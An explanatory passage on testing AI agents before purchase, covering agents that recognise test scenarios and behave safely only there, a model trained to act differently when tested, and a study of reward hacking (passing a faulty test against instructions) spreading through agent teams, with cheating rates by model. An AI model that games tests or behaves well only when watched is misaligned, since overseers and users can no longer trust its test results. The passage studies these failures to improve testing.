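Suppose an agent recognises nine in ten test scenarios and always behaves safely in them, but fails 5 per cent of the scenarios it takes for real. It then fails only 0.5 per cent of test scenarios and has a 22 per cent chance of passing 299 in a row, even though it fails 5 per cent of the time in use, where nothing looks like a test. If it recognised every test scenario, it would pass a run of any length.

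The bound could still be useful if the tester knew that one test scenario in ten seemed real to the agent. Scenarios that seem real would then be ten times as common in use as in the test, so a clean run of 299 scenarios would support an upper bound of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. But nobody can reliably measure the share of test scenarios that seem real from the agent's remarks.

Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by building scenarios from records of real work, and the EvalDetectBench program can measure how recognisable a set of scenarios is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which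 a buyer of a sealed agent doesn't have.

### Agents that copy one another

An agent that is safe alone may behave differently in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each model session as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at passing that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

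In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
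| No cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in such a network | 44% |

The contrast between 4 and 94 per cent probably overstates the effect, because the teams produced their own records and cheats may have appeared mainly on problems where cheating was tempting. A controlled experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Including one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. The effect is still large, but gpt-5.6-luna's starting rate was far above 7 per cent.

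Small details of the set-up can change a test's result. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Four of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If those cases were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on its cheating rate would be 3.5 per cent. However, most of Vaid's groups of 84 were six attempts at each of 14 problems, which weakens the evidence. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

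Cheating could carry over to later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Resetting an agent's conversation between scenarios therefore removes most of this carry-over, but the tester should also clear any notes and shared records.

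Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in other work. But they show that one agent's failure can make the next more likely. Multiplying the success rate from one agent's clean run therefore doesn't give a reliable success rate for a team.

A buyer who plans to use a team of agents should test the whole team, count each complete run as one scenario, and fail the run if any agent breaks a rule. The tester can plant a violation in a separate set of runs to find out how far it would spread.
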